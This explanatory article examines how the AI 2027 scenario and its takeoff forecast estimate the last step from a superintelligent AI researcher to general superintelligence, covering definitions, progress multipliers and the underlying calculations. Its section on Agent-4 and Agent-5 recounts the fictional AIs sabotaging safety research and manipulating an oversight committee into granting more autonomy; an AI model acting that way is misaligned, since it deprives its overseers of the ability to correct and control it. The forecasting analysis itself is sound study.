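# The last step from superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence

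## The milestones that lead up to the last step

General superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is a hypothetical AI that is far better than any human at every cognitive task. In forecasts of a rapid AI takeoff, companies first automate their own research, and the automated researchers then build better AI researchers. The last step of a takeoff begins with a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than any human at AI research, and ends with general superintelligence.

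In AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, this step takes a few weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean were its main authors, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the reasoning behind its pace in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*. They call the error margins wide, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The story reaches general superintelligence in December 2027, while the forecast's median date is April 2028. Lifland explained in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the forecast came late in the project, when moving the story's dates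 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

### Software and computing power

AI improves when companies use more computing power to train and run their systems, and when researchers improve the software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into ability. A better training method gives a company a more capable system from the same chips, or the same system for less money. Software accounts for about half of current progress, according to the scenario.

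Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because its feedback loop is shorter. An AI that finds a better training algorithm can use it almost immediately, but a better chip must first be manufactured in quantity. They therefore assume that the computing power used for training does not grow during the takeoff. If AI still reached superintelligence within months or a few years, that would be a software-driven intelligence explosion.

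Computing power still matters under this assumption, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments that compete for the same chips. Most of the numbers in the forecast are guesses about how much this shortage of chips slows an enormous workforce.

### The four milestones

The table lists the milestones, their dates in the "race" ending, and the median values from the forecast. The paragraphs below explain the last two columns.

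| Milestone | Reached in the story | Human-only time to the next milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of zero) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| General superintelligence (ASI) | December 2027 | none | 2,000 |

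A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies. In the story, this is Agent-3. Its predecessor, Agent-2, is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments. With Agent-3, a researcher can describe an experiment and have working code almost immediately. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed.

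Human scientists still decide what Agent-3 should work on. A SAR takes over that job too. It chooses which idea gets the chips, interprets the result and picks the next experiment at the level of the best human researcher.

A SIAR is far better than that researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland loosely equate the improvement with a SIAR needing a tenth of the experimental resources that a SAR needs to make the same algorithmic advance.

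ASI extends this superiority to every cognitive task. It could plan a lobbying campaign or a weapons research programme better than any human specialist, which the definition of a SIAR does not require.

### Human-only time, the progress multiplier and research taste

Suppose OpenBrain has just built a superhuman coder but forbids its staff to use it for research. The number of researchers and the stock of chips stay the same, and nobody may use more computing power to train a system than the superhuman coder took. The human-only time for the step from superhuman coder to SAR is the number of years these researchers would need to complete it. This measures how hard a step is before accounting for any help from AI, and it includes the way discoveries get harder to find. Lifland told AXRP that this measure was the method's biggest weakness, since it is hard to know how to ask anyone for such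 a number. Kokotajlo supplied ideas for some of the values, and Lifland roughly extrapolated them to further milestones.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster software improves with AI doing research than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI achieves what five weeks without it would. The figure covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so it is far lower than the speed at which the AIs think. It is also relative to the pace of human research. In an example from the first half of the scenario, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, human research halves the cost of training a given model every year, so a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days. That could not go on for long. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs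 would hit them within a few weeks.

Calendar time is human-only time divided by the multiplier. For the step from superhuman coder to SAR, the scenario starts from about 3.5 human-only years. That would take 8.4 months at a constant multiplier of 5, or 1.7 months at a constant 25. In the scenario, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 as the AIs improve, so the step takes about four months.

The value of 5 follows from the chip shortage. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, but running experiments and discussing their results take nearly as long as before. The company gains speed by using its chips better. It can use all of them on its most promising project for a while, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failed runs early. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their guesses for each effect, got 5.8 and settled on 5.

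For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland began with researchers who work 30 times faster. Each has only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of subjective time, which, according to small informal polls, would cut progress to about 22% of the full rate and leave a multiplier of 7. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies that by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. The shared blind spots of near-identical copies take away some of the gain, which brings the total to 26. A separate survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave 24 after adjustments. But applying the method used for the superhuman coder to the SAR gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected this as too high and concede that it also casts doubt on the coder's multiplier of 5.

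Above the SAR, the multiplier depends on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at drawing the right conclusions from the results. The chip shortage eventually limits the gains from faster coding. Lifland recalled that in the authors' newer model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up software progress only about 15-fold. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much from the same chips.

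Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which taste alone accounted for 3.25. The forecast treats the distance from SAR to SIAR as two such improvements in taste, which together raise the progress multiplier about tenfold, from 25 to 250. For ASI they added another factor of eight, which allows for diminishing returns. The two multipliers for the last step therefore depend on eight people's impressions of their colleagues, and on the assumption that better taste keeps speeding up research far above the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend that assumption on the grounds that returns do not seem to level off among the best humans. Direct evidence is missing.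 Lifland told AXRP that, at least in public, essentially nobody had studied how quickly AI systems gain research taste as they become more capable in general.

### From Agent-4 to Agent-5

By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. Monitoring turns up signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

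Agent-4's main task is then to design its successor. It works out how its own neural network functions (mechanistic interpretability). Training had left the network with millions of overlapping rules of thumb, and Agent-4 replaces them with cleaner, more general procedures, many of them in readable code. The new system, Agent-5, is the story's SIAR. OpenBrain begins using it internally in November 2027 and runs 400,000 copies that share a memory.

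In AI 2027, OpenBrain has not trained Agent-5 specifically for other fields, but Agent-5 can teach itself from easily available materials and quickly overtake the top human experts. It does this first in office politics. By learning from the company's emails and Slack messages, it becomes better than any group of humans at persuading the oversight committee to grant it more autonomy. By December it is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, and designing a growing range of software products for everyone else. AI 2027 dates general superintelligence to that month, which makes the step somewhat shorter than its forecast's median of about two months.

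In the story, Agent-5 continues to be rewired, and by mid-2028 it is far beyond the top human geniuses in every field. It becomes ASI without a new system or a named breakthrough. Nearly all of the last step therefore depends on the assumption that an AI built to excel at AI research can learn everything else quickly and mostly by itself.

On 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced the forecast with a new model that allows computing power to grow and treats coding and research taste separately. It starts from an easier milestone, an AI that can replace all of a company's human coders but need not be faster or more numerous than they are. Lifland's median time from that milestone to superintelligence is two years, and he gives roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. The original forecast had a median of about one year from the superhuman coder. Part of the difference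 comes from the earlier starting point, so we can't tell from the two medians alone how much his view of the takeoff has changed.

### Why the length of the step matters

If the last step took weeks, governments would face an AI that surpasses them at strategy and persuasion almost as soon as it surpassed its makers at AI research. A long last step would leave years in which AI is superhuman at AI research but not at strategy, politics or biology. In the story, Agent-5 keeps its autonomy by outmanoeuvring the committee that could stop it, and a system that excelled only at AI research might not manage that. Legislators and safety researchers would also have time to respond during those years. Lifland similarly told AXRP that he worries less about slow takeoffs because people can still do something about them later.

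### Where AI research stands now

As of November 2026, published figures still place AI companies below the first milestone. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an index of how much of its AI research is automated. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, whereas a superhuman coder would need no help with any of the coding. The ratings deserve some caution because Anthropic used Claude models to make them.

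A newer report, from 5 November, follows an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Humans remain in control of the work. Employees who used the newest internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times the normal level. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is consistent with faster workers soon running into other limits, but the self-reports may also be inflated. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and considers anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. It also warned that the underlying index covers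 easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gains, and that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report most of the evidence METR found most useful.

METR's figure measures all progress, while AI 2027's multiplier measures only software progress. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power has kept growing as before, AI's share of the speedup roughly corresponds to a software multiplier of about 2.4, or between 1.5 and 4 over METR's plausible range. The true value would be a little higher because AI was already helping researchers somewhat in the earlier period. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 2 to 3 around January 2027. On this one measure, Anthropic is close to the scenario's schedule and roughly halfway to the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, seven months after the SAR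 arrives in the scenario.

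## What counts as general superintelligence

A company can estimate what share of its research is done by AI, as Anthropic has tried to, but general superintelligence is harder to recognise. The definition "far better than any human at every cognitive task" leaves open how much better the AI must be, which humans it must beat and what counts as a task. The last step takes longer under a stricter definition.

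### The doubled-gap rule

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure "far better" by the gap in skill between the median and the best person in a group. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the best researcher at a leading AI company by twice the gap between that researcher and the company's median one. ASI exceeds the best professional at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the best and the median professional.

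If the best person is g times as good as the median person, the gap between them is the logarithm of g. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so an AI that is twice this gap above the best person is g² times as good as the best person and g³ times as good as the median.

| Example | Best relative to median (g) | AI relative to best (g²) | AI relative to median (g³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field where people differ little | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
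| Research taste, from AI 2027's survey | 3.25 | 10.6 | 34 |
| All research skills, from the same survey | 6.25 | 39 | 244 |

How large a lead counts as "far better" depends on the profession. The forecast uses the figure for research taste, which makes a SIAR about 10 times as good as the best human researcher. In a field where the best professional is only 1.3 times as good as the median, an AI that is 1.7 times as good as the best meets the standard for ASI.

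Squaring also magnifies errors. If the eight survey respondents had put the value of taste at 2 instead of 3.25, a SIAR would need to be 4 times as good as the best researcher. At 5, it would need to be 25 times as good. The survey also asked how much faster a whole company's research would go, which depends partly on its supply of chips, while the definition counts only the researchers' skill. If a chip shortage hides some of the difference between good and average researchers, the true g is above 3.25 and a SIAR would need to be better than the forecast assumes.

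The wording of the SIAR definition adds some confusion. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the AI's lead over the best researcher is "2 doublings more" than the best researcher's lead over the median, and they treat this as equivalent to twice the distance on a logarithmic scale. But doubling the logarithmic distance squares g, while two more doublings multiply it by four. Multiplying by four gives 13 instead of 10.6 for research taste, and 5.2 instead of 1.7 for the field where people differ little. The two versions agree only when g is 4. The forecast's calculations use the square.

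Besides meeting the skill requirement, a SIAR must finish tasks 30 times faster than the best researcher, and the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe ASI as roughly "an SAR but for every cognitive task", which suggests that similar requirements for speed and number of copies apply in every field, though they give no separate figures for ASI.

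### Ceilings and missing scales

The rule works poorly for tasks with a ceiling. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the best player is no better than the median. That makes g equal to 1, and an ASI only has to match the best player. Draughts is harder for people, but perfect play by both sides still ends in a draw. Since top players seldom lose, even a flawless program could not achieve ten times their results.

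Forecasting accuracy also has a limit. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they overwhelm a weather forecast, and greater intelligence cannot recover information that nobody collected. Suppose the median forecaster correctly predicts whether it will rain in ten days 60% of the time, the best forecaster manages 80%, and chaos limits everyone to 90%. Then g is 1.33, and an ASI would have to be right 142% of the time, which is impossible.

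*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists several limits that would constrain any superintelligence, including limits on prediction, the speed of light, questions that no computer program can settle, and the time that physical processes take. It adds that these limits rarely show whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

If the definition is taken literally, ASI is impossible if even one cognitive task has a low ceiling, meaning that the best possible performance is not much better than the best human's. Lifland described superintelligence more loosely to AXRP, as an AI much better than the best human at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. One could also count a task as passed once the AI reaches its ceiling. Either change would solve the problem with the definition, but the AI still couldn't do much better than humans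 at those tasks. If elections or wars are nearly as unpredictable to an ASI as to the best human analysts, it will have to win them by some means other than better forecasts.

Many tasks have no agreed scale, and the rule can set different requirements depending on the scale we choose. If we count the same rain forecasters' errors instead of their successes, the median forecaster is wrong 40% of the time and the best 20%. Then g is 2, and an ASI must be wrong only 5% of the time. The required 95% accuracy still exceeds the 90% ceiling, but it is very different from the 142% required when we count successes.

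The results are stranger for novels. Suppose the median novelist sells 10,000 copies and the most popular one sells 10 million. Measured by sales, g is 1,000, and an ASI would have to sell 10 trillion copies. If readers instead rate the median novel 4 out of 10 and the best one 5.2, an ASI needs a rating of only 8.8. Negotiation and political strategy have no obvious scale, although these are the skills that let Agent-5 outmanoeuvre its overseers in the story.

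The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, partly addressed this in December 2025 by measuring gaps in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and in a bell curve about two-thirds of people lie within one of them from the average. The new method has three steps:

1. Imagine an unlimited supply of researchers like those at the company, for instance by hiring from parallel Earths.
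2. Find what share of them the AI outperforms.
3. Convert this share into the number of standard deviations above the median that it would represent on a bell curve.

A SIAR must then be twice as far above the best researcher, in standard deviations, as that researcher is above the median. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is about 9.3 standard deviations above the median. Only about one in 10²⁰ hypothetical researchers would be as good.

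This method needs only a ranking, so it no longer matters whether we count successes or errors. If the logarithms of people's skill follow a bell curve, it gives the same answer as squaring g. But nobody has observed a one-in-10²⁰ researcher, so any claim that an AI has reached this level relies on extrapolating from the human range. Ceilings also remain a problem, because an AI with a perfect score can only tie with the imaginary people who also reach the maximum.

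The December version also drops the requirements for 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies. Instead, a SIAR must do its research using 1% of the company's computing power and be able to take over all of the company's coding using 5%.

### Which humans the AI must beat

The April 2025 definitions measure a SIAR against the staff of one company and an ASI against a whole profession. This difference matters even within AI research. Leading companies hire selectively, so their median researcher is probably better than the profession's. Suppose a company's median researcher is twice as good, and the best researcher in the world works there. Then g is 6.5 across the profession, compared with 3.25 within the company. An ASI would have to be 42 times as good at AI research as the best researcher, which is four times as good as a SIAR.

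The last step therefore requires a larger lead over the best human in one field (depth) and such a lead in more fields (breadth). Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute more of the step to depth than to breadth.

Professions also differ in how selective they are. The median mathematician has already got through many examinations and job searches, which narrows the gap between them and the best mathematician. In a profession that admits almost everybody, the gap is wider, so the rule sets a higher bar for no good reason. To remove this effect, the AI Futures Project replaced the actual median professional with a hypothetical one, the median person among everybody who took the SAT (an American university entrance test), if given professional training for the task.

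Suppose the best mathematician is 5 times as good as the median mathematician, but 10 times as good as the median SAT-taker would be with a mathematician's training. Under the logarithmic version of the rule, using the median SAT-taker as the baseline raises the bar from 25 times the best mathematician's level to 100 times. This baseline makes professions easier to compare, and it raises the standard most in the most selective ones. It also makes the standard harder to check, because nobody will ever train all SAT-takers as mathematicians.

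### The remote-work test

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project also added a milestone between human level and superintelligence, called top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). A TED-AI is at least as good as the top human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan from the organisation's later scenario, AI 2040, in which the world would pause AI development at this level in the mid-2030s. Pausing there only makes sense if TED-AI is well short of superintelligence.

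The AI Futures Project turned both milestones into a test in which the AI is dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A TED-AI could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. An ASI could do this too, while outperforming the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, with the median defined by SAT-takers.

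**Remote jobs.** A remote job is one that a person can do through a computer, such as programming, accounting or much legal work. The test excludes nursing, construction and surgery, so an AI could pass it in a world without capable robots. This fits the order of events in AI 2027. As Lifland explained to AXRP, the intelligence explosion comes in 2027 and an industrial explosion follows in 2028, when the AIs build robots that build more robots. The test includes some scientific jobs, such as that of a biologist who analyses data from home, but not that of a colleague who grows the cells. An ASI must therefore be superb at designing and interpreting experiments, but it does not have to carry them out.

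The 95% threshold keeps the definition from depending on a few odd tasks that leave little room to outperform humans. But the test counts jobs without weighing their importance. Virologists, cryptographers and military strategists are few, so an AI could be mediocre at all three professions and still pass. Someone worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks would want to know which jobs are in the other 5%.

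The "present day" clause fixes the list of jobs. Without it, an AI might never automate 95% of the jobs that exist at the time, because as AI takes over some work, people move into whatever it does badly. The clause also requires the AI to cope with the present economy as it is, without infrastructure that earlier AIs have built for it.

A large company's resources, on a natural reading, include computing power, money and staff. The AI may use them to buy data, pay experts to explain their work and send people to look at things it cannot see. An AI with the same abilities might fail without these resources.

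The AI has three months to prepare, so it doesn't need to know anything about tax law on the first day. It can read the literature, practise on old cases and train specialised versions of itself. If it thinks 50 times as fast as a human, as Agent-4 does in the story, each copy gets twelve and a half years of thinking in those three months. Thinking faster doesn't speed up events outside the computer, so it would still have to wait two years to see how a two-year lawsuit ends.

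A TED-AI need not do all of these jobs at once, since there may not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. This rules out an AI that needs an entire data centre to match any one expert. The definition of ASI does not repeat this limit on computing power.

AI 2027's median for the last step is about two months, which is less than the three months the test allows for preparation. A SIAR that could reach the required level in the other fields within three months would already count as ASI on the day its makers finished it, so the last step would take no time. Forecasts that use the April and December definitions therefore predict somewhat different endpoints, even when both are labeled ASI.

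### Bostrom's and DeepMind's definitions

Both versions of AI 2027's definition are attempts to quantify an older idea. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" allows exceptions where performance has a ceiling, and "greatly" doesn't require a scale. But two people could accept his definition, observe the same AI and disagree about whether it qualifies.

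Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually all domains of human activity. Human-level AI, by their definition, matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, does not qualify as ASI because its skill covers only one domain.

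One illustration of the standard compares an ASI with tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using 2010 technology. The ASI should reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because a group with modern technology and enough time could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that requires an ASI to perform as well alone as with human help. They decided against it partly because it might be much harder to meet if people with AI tools can go far beyond today's human level.

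DeepMind's definition requires an ASI to beat an entire research field, rather than just its best member, but allows the ASI to consist of millions of copies working together. A group of 20,000 experts puts in 200,000 years of work over a decade. OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4, at 50 times human speed, would do the equivalent of 15 million years of thinking in one year. On problems that many workers can divide among themselves, an AI company might outperform a whole field even if no single copy were better than the best expert. AI 2027's definition does require each copy to be better, and its doubled gap may well be the harder standard in chess, where a thousand advisers add little to one grandmaster.

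DeepMind's definition is based on a mathematical ideal, the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. Because the score is an average, it still works if a few tasks have low performance ceilings. No computer can calculate it exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only to show that intelligence forms a continuum with a top end. AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody can build, is at the top because it achieves the highest possible score.

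AIXI, the most intelligent agent in theory, is an extremely good learner that starts out knowing nothing about the world, including medicine and law. It considers every computable explanation of what it observes, favours the simpler ones and learns from experience which of them hold up. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model, which has already absorbed its training data. The fair comparison is with the method that trained the model.

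### Skill held, skill acquired and discoveries made

Skill in a field, the ability to learn a new field and the ability to make discoveries are different. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but can't learn law from a textbook, and many excellent doctors never discover a treatment. An AI could use any of these abilities to help a hospital treat a rare cancer. It might already know as much as the best oncologist and propose the best existing treatment within minutes. It might instead know little about cancer but reach the oncologist's level after six weeks with textbooks and patient records. Or it might find a treatment that no oncologist knew.

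| Definition | Skill the AI must already hold | Time allowed for learning | New discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIAR | AI research | None | Not required in advance |
| ASI, April 2025 | Every cognitive task | None | Not required in advance |
| TED-AI | No particular field | Three months | Not required in advance |
| ASI, December 2025 | No particular field | Three months | Not required in advance |
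| Bostrom | Virtually all domains | None | Not required in advance |
| DeepMind's ASI | No particular field | A tenth of the human group's time | Required where the problem calls for them |

The entries of "none" are the natural reading of definitions that do not mention learning time. Someone could argue that an AI that can master any field in an afternoon already meets these definitions in practice. That argument gets weaker if learning takes months, and the December test resolves the question by setting a time limit.

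An AI can meet these definitions before it has made any discoveries, as long as it is able to make them. Some researchers work remotely, so an AI that automates their jobs must have that ability. DeepMind's definition comes closest to requiring actual discoveries, because the AI has to outdo tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, who would normally discover a good deal. But the comparison is hypothetical, so an AI could qualify before anyone had given it a problem of that size.

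In the story, Agent-5 acquires its political skills in the weeks after OpenBrain starts using it. Under the December 2025 test, it might have counted as ASI from the start if its learning took it far enough beyond the best humans. No definition in the table requires it to have cured a disease. If general superintelligence required proven discoveries in every field, the last step could not end until the slowest necessary experiment was finished, and clinical trials of a new drug usually take years.

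## How the forecasts calculate the length of the last step

To get from a superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence, an AI has to gain both depth and breadth. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much better it would have to become, how many years human researchers would need to improve it that much, and how much AI would speed up the work. Their median estimate for the length of the last step was 0.16 years, or about 58 days.

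### The distance in jumps

Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the distance in jumps. One jump is the distance from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), or two gaps among a leading company's researchers. Each gap multiplies research taste by 3.25, so a jump multiplies it by about ten.

For depth, the forecasters needed to know how much wider the gap between the best and the median is across the whole profession than within a leading company. They guessed that the median machine-learning professional is slightly better than the worst researcher at a leading company. If that worst researcher is as far below the company's median as the best is above it, the best researcher is two company gaps above the worst and slightly less than two above the median professional. An ASI must lead the best researcher by twice the distance between the best researcher and the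 median professional, which is slightly less than four company gaps. A SIAR already leads by two, so slightly less than two gaps remain, or slightly less than one jump.

For breadth, the forecasters added half a jump, which is one company gap. This is a guess, not based on any survey or experiment. They expect much of an AI's research skill to carry over to other fields, so an AI that is already extremely good at AI research would not need to become much more capable to be good enough at everything else, especially if its makers also trained it on tasks that teach general skills. If the guess is right, by the time the AI's research taste has improved by another factor of 3.25, it will also meet the standard for ASI in law, biology and political strategy.

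The total came to 1.25 jumps, which leaves 0.75 for depth. Kokotajlo and Lifland then raised the median to 1.5, with an 80% range from 0.3 to 7.5. They say this is because they expect the returns to research effort to increase. This looks like a slip, since increasing returns would shorten the step, and elsewhere in the forecast they expect returns to fall.

The figure of 0.75 jumps for depth doesn't quite match another guess in the same forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the median researcher at a leading company probably has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. A factor of 3 implies a depth of 0.93 jumps, and a factor of 10 implies 1.95. A depth of 0.75 implies a factor of only about 2.4. The range of 0.3 to 7.5 easily includes all these depths, but the median may be somewhat low.

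### From jumps to human-only years

To convert jumps into years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of the total research done so far improves AI by the same factor. Each jump therefore requires multiplying that total by a fixed number, and each takes more years than the one before.

The forecasters counted research in years of work at the pace of 2025. By their quick estimate, about 10 such years will have gone into AI by the time it can replace a leading company's median researcher. Human researchers would need another 5 to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), for a total of 15. The step from median researcher to SAR covers one gap in ability and multiplies the research total by 1.5. The step from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) covers two such gaps, so it multiplies the total by 1.5 squared, or 2.25. The total therefore grows from 15 years to 33.75,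 and human researchers alone would need 18.75 years to make up the difference. The published median is rounded to 19.

The last step continues the same calculation:

human-only years = (S + Y) × ((S + Y) / S)^J − (S + Y)

S is the research total at SAR, Y is the number of human-only years from SAR to SIAR, and J is the number of jumps from SIAR to ASI. If S is 15, Y is 18.75 and J is 1.5, the total has to grow from 33.75 years at SIAR to about 114 at ASI, which would take human researchers about 80 years.

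The published median of 95 years comes from a simulation in which Kokotajlo and Lifland drew many random values for the uncertain inputs. It can therefore differ from the result of putting the median inputs into the formula.

The 80% range runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. The upper end is so high because J is an exponent and because the same slow research counts twice. If humans needed 25 years (the top of the forecast's 80% range) instead of 5 to get from the median researcher to a SAR, S would be 35 and Y about 394. The last step would then take about 18,000 human-only years at 1.5 jumps and about 790,000 at 3 jumps. These figures extrapolate a rule of thumb about a few decades of AI research to a span longer than human history, so we can learn little from them except that the model has almost no upper limit.

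Smaller changes to the earlier steps also affect the length of the last one. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked through a second case for the SAR, in which the stretch from the median researcher takes 10 human-only years instead of 5. They carried this case only as far as the SIAR, which would take 60 years. With these numbers, the formula for the last step gives 560 years instead of 80. Doubling one guess about AI research therefore makes the last step seven times as long, even if the assumptions about other fields stay the same.

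### From human-only years to two months

At a constant multiplier of 250, 95 human-only years would take 0.38 calendar years, or about 139 days. But the AI keeps improving during the step. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise from 250 to 2,000 exponentially, so that each equal share of the human-only work raises it by the same proportion. Halfway through the 95 years of work it stands at about 707. The time is then

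95 / 250 × (1 − 1/8) / ln 8 = 95 / 250 × 0.42 = 0.16 years,

where 8 is the ratio of the two multipliers. This matches the published median.

Lifland told AXRP that the division is legitimate because the multiplier compares AI with human researchers at the same stage of the problem, when the easy discoveries have been made and the hard ones remain.

The exact multiplier for ASI has little effect on the length of the step. Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that if one jump multiplies the speed of research by 10, then 1.25 jumps would multiply it by about 18, but they lowered this to 8 to allow for diminishing returns. Using 18 would shorten the step from eight weeks to about six and a half. An error in both multipliers would have a much larger effect. If they were 25 and 200, the step would take 1.6 years.

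### Why the median dates are five months apart

The forecast's median dates are November 2027 for a SIAR and April 2028 for ASI. These dates are five months apart, although the median length of the step between them is two months.

Both figures can be right because the median of a total can be longer than the sum of the medians when some outcomes are very long. Suppose an AI company has to complete two steps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 months. Each step has a median of 2 months, so the median date for finishing the first is month 2. The two steps together have nine equally likely totals: 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 months. The middle one is 7. The median dates are therefore five months apart, even though the second step has a median length of two months. The gap is longer because a slow step, whether first or second, adds four months to the total compared with the median,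 while a quick one saves only one month.

Lifland gave AXRP a similar example from his newer forecasts. His median dates for an AI that can replace a company's coders and for TED-AI are three years apart, but his median estimate of the time between them is 1.25 years.

The two-month figure estimates how much warning a SIAR would give before ASI. April 2028, or whatever date has replaced it, is more useful for planning around the arrival of ASI because it includes the chance of delays along the way.

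### How much of the step is breadth

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish no separate length for breadth, but their formula implies one. With their original 1.25 jumps and the other inputs at their medians, the whole step needs 59 human-only years and lasts about 36 days. Depth accounts for 28 of those years and breadth for the other 31. If breadth comes last, the AI completes it in about ten days, because the multiplier has by then risen to about 670 and is still climbing. If breadth comes first, it takes about 19 days. A real AI would presumably improve in both at once.

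In AI 2027's calculation, an AI takes one and a half to three weeks to extend its superiority from one field to all of them. The table shows how long the whole step takes if breadth is more than half a jump, while depth stays at 0.75 jumps and the multiplier still rises from 250 to 2,000.

| Breadth in jumps | Total jumps | Human-only years | Length of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 59 | 36 days |
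| 1 | 1.75 | 106 | 65 days |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 176 | 108 days |
| 3 | 3.75 | 670 | 14 months |
| 5 | 5.75 | 3,500 | 6 years |

Even if Kokotajlo and Lifland underestimated breadth by a factor of three, the last step would still take less than four months. It would take a tenfold underestimate for the step to last six years. So even if other fields are somewhat harder to master than the forecast assumes, that isn't a reason to expect a slow last step.

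Without the multiplier, the same 1.25 jumps would take 59 years. The multiplier speeds research up to almost 600 times the human pace on average, which shortens any plausible number of jumps to weeks or months. The objection that the multiplier, which covers only software progress, doesn't apply to all of breadth is therefore more promising than disputing the number of jumps. The forecast applies the multiplier to everything between a SIAR and ASI. If part of breadth depends on something that faster software research can't supply, such as the result of a two-year clinical trial, the full time for that part has to be added to the total.

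### What the range leaves out

The 80% range for the last step is 0.01 years (about four days) to more than 100 years. A tenth of the simulations therefore still lack general superintelligence a hundred years after the first SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this 90th percentile is probably too high. They kept it because the forecast holds training compute fixed, and software improvements alone could conceivably slow dramatically before reaching ASI.

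The range is also too narrow because Kokotajlo and Lifland, for lack of time, used single values for the multipliers and varied only the human-only years. Their estimate for the SAR's multiplier had a 90% range from 8 to 139 under one method and from 5 to 112 under another. The simulation included none of this uncertainty, which also affects the multipliers for a SIAR and an ASI because they build on the SAR's.

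AI 2027 also includes estimates from four outside professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. All four estimated the length of the step from superhuman coder to SAR, and three of them also estimated the step from SAR to SIAR. Their published estimates don't cover the last step, so that forecast relies on its authors' judgement alone.

| Step | Kokotajlo and Lifland, median | FutureSearch, median | Kokotajlo and Lifland, 90th percentile | FutureSearch, 90th percentile |
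|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 0.3 years | 0.55 years | 0.95 years | 2.1 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 0.3 years | 1 year | 56 years | 2.1 years |

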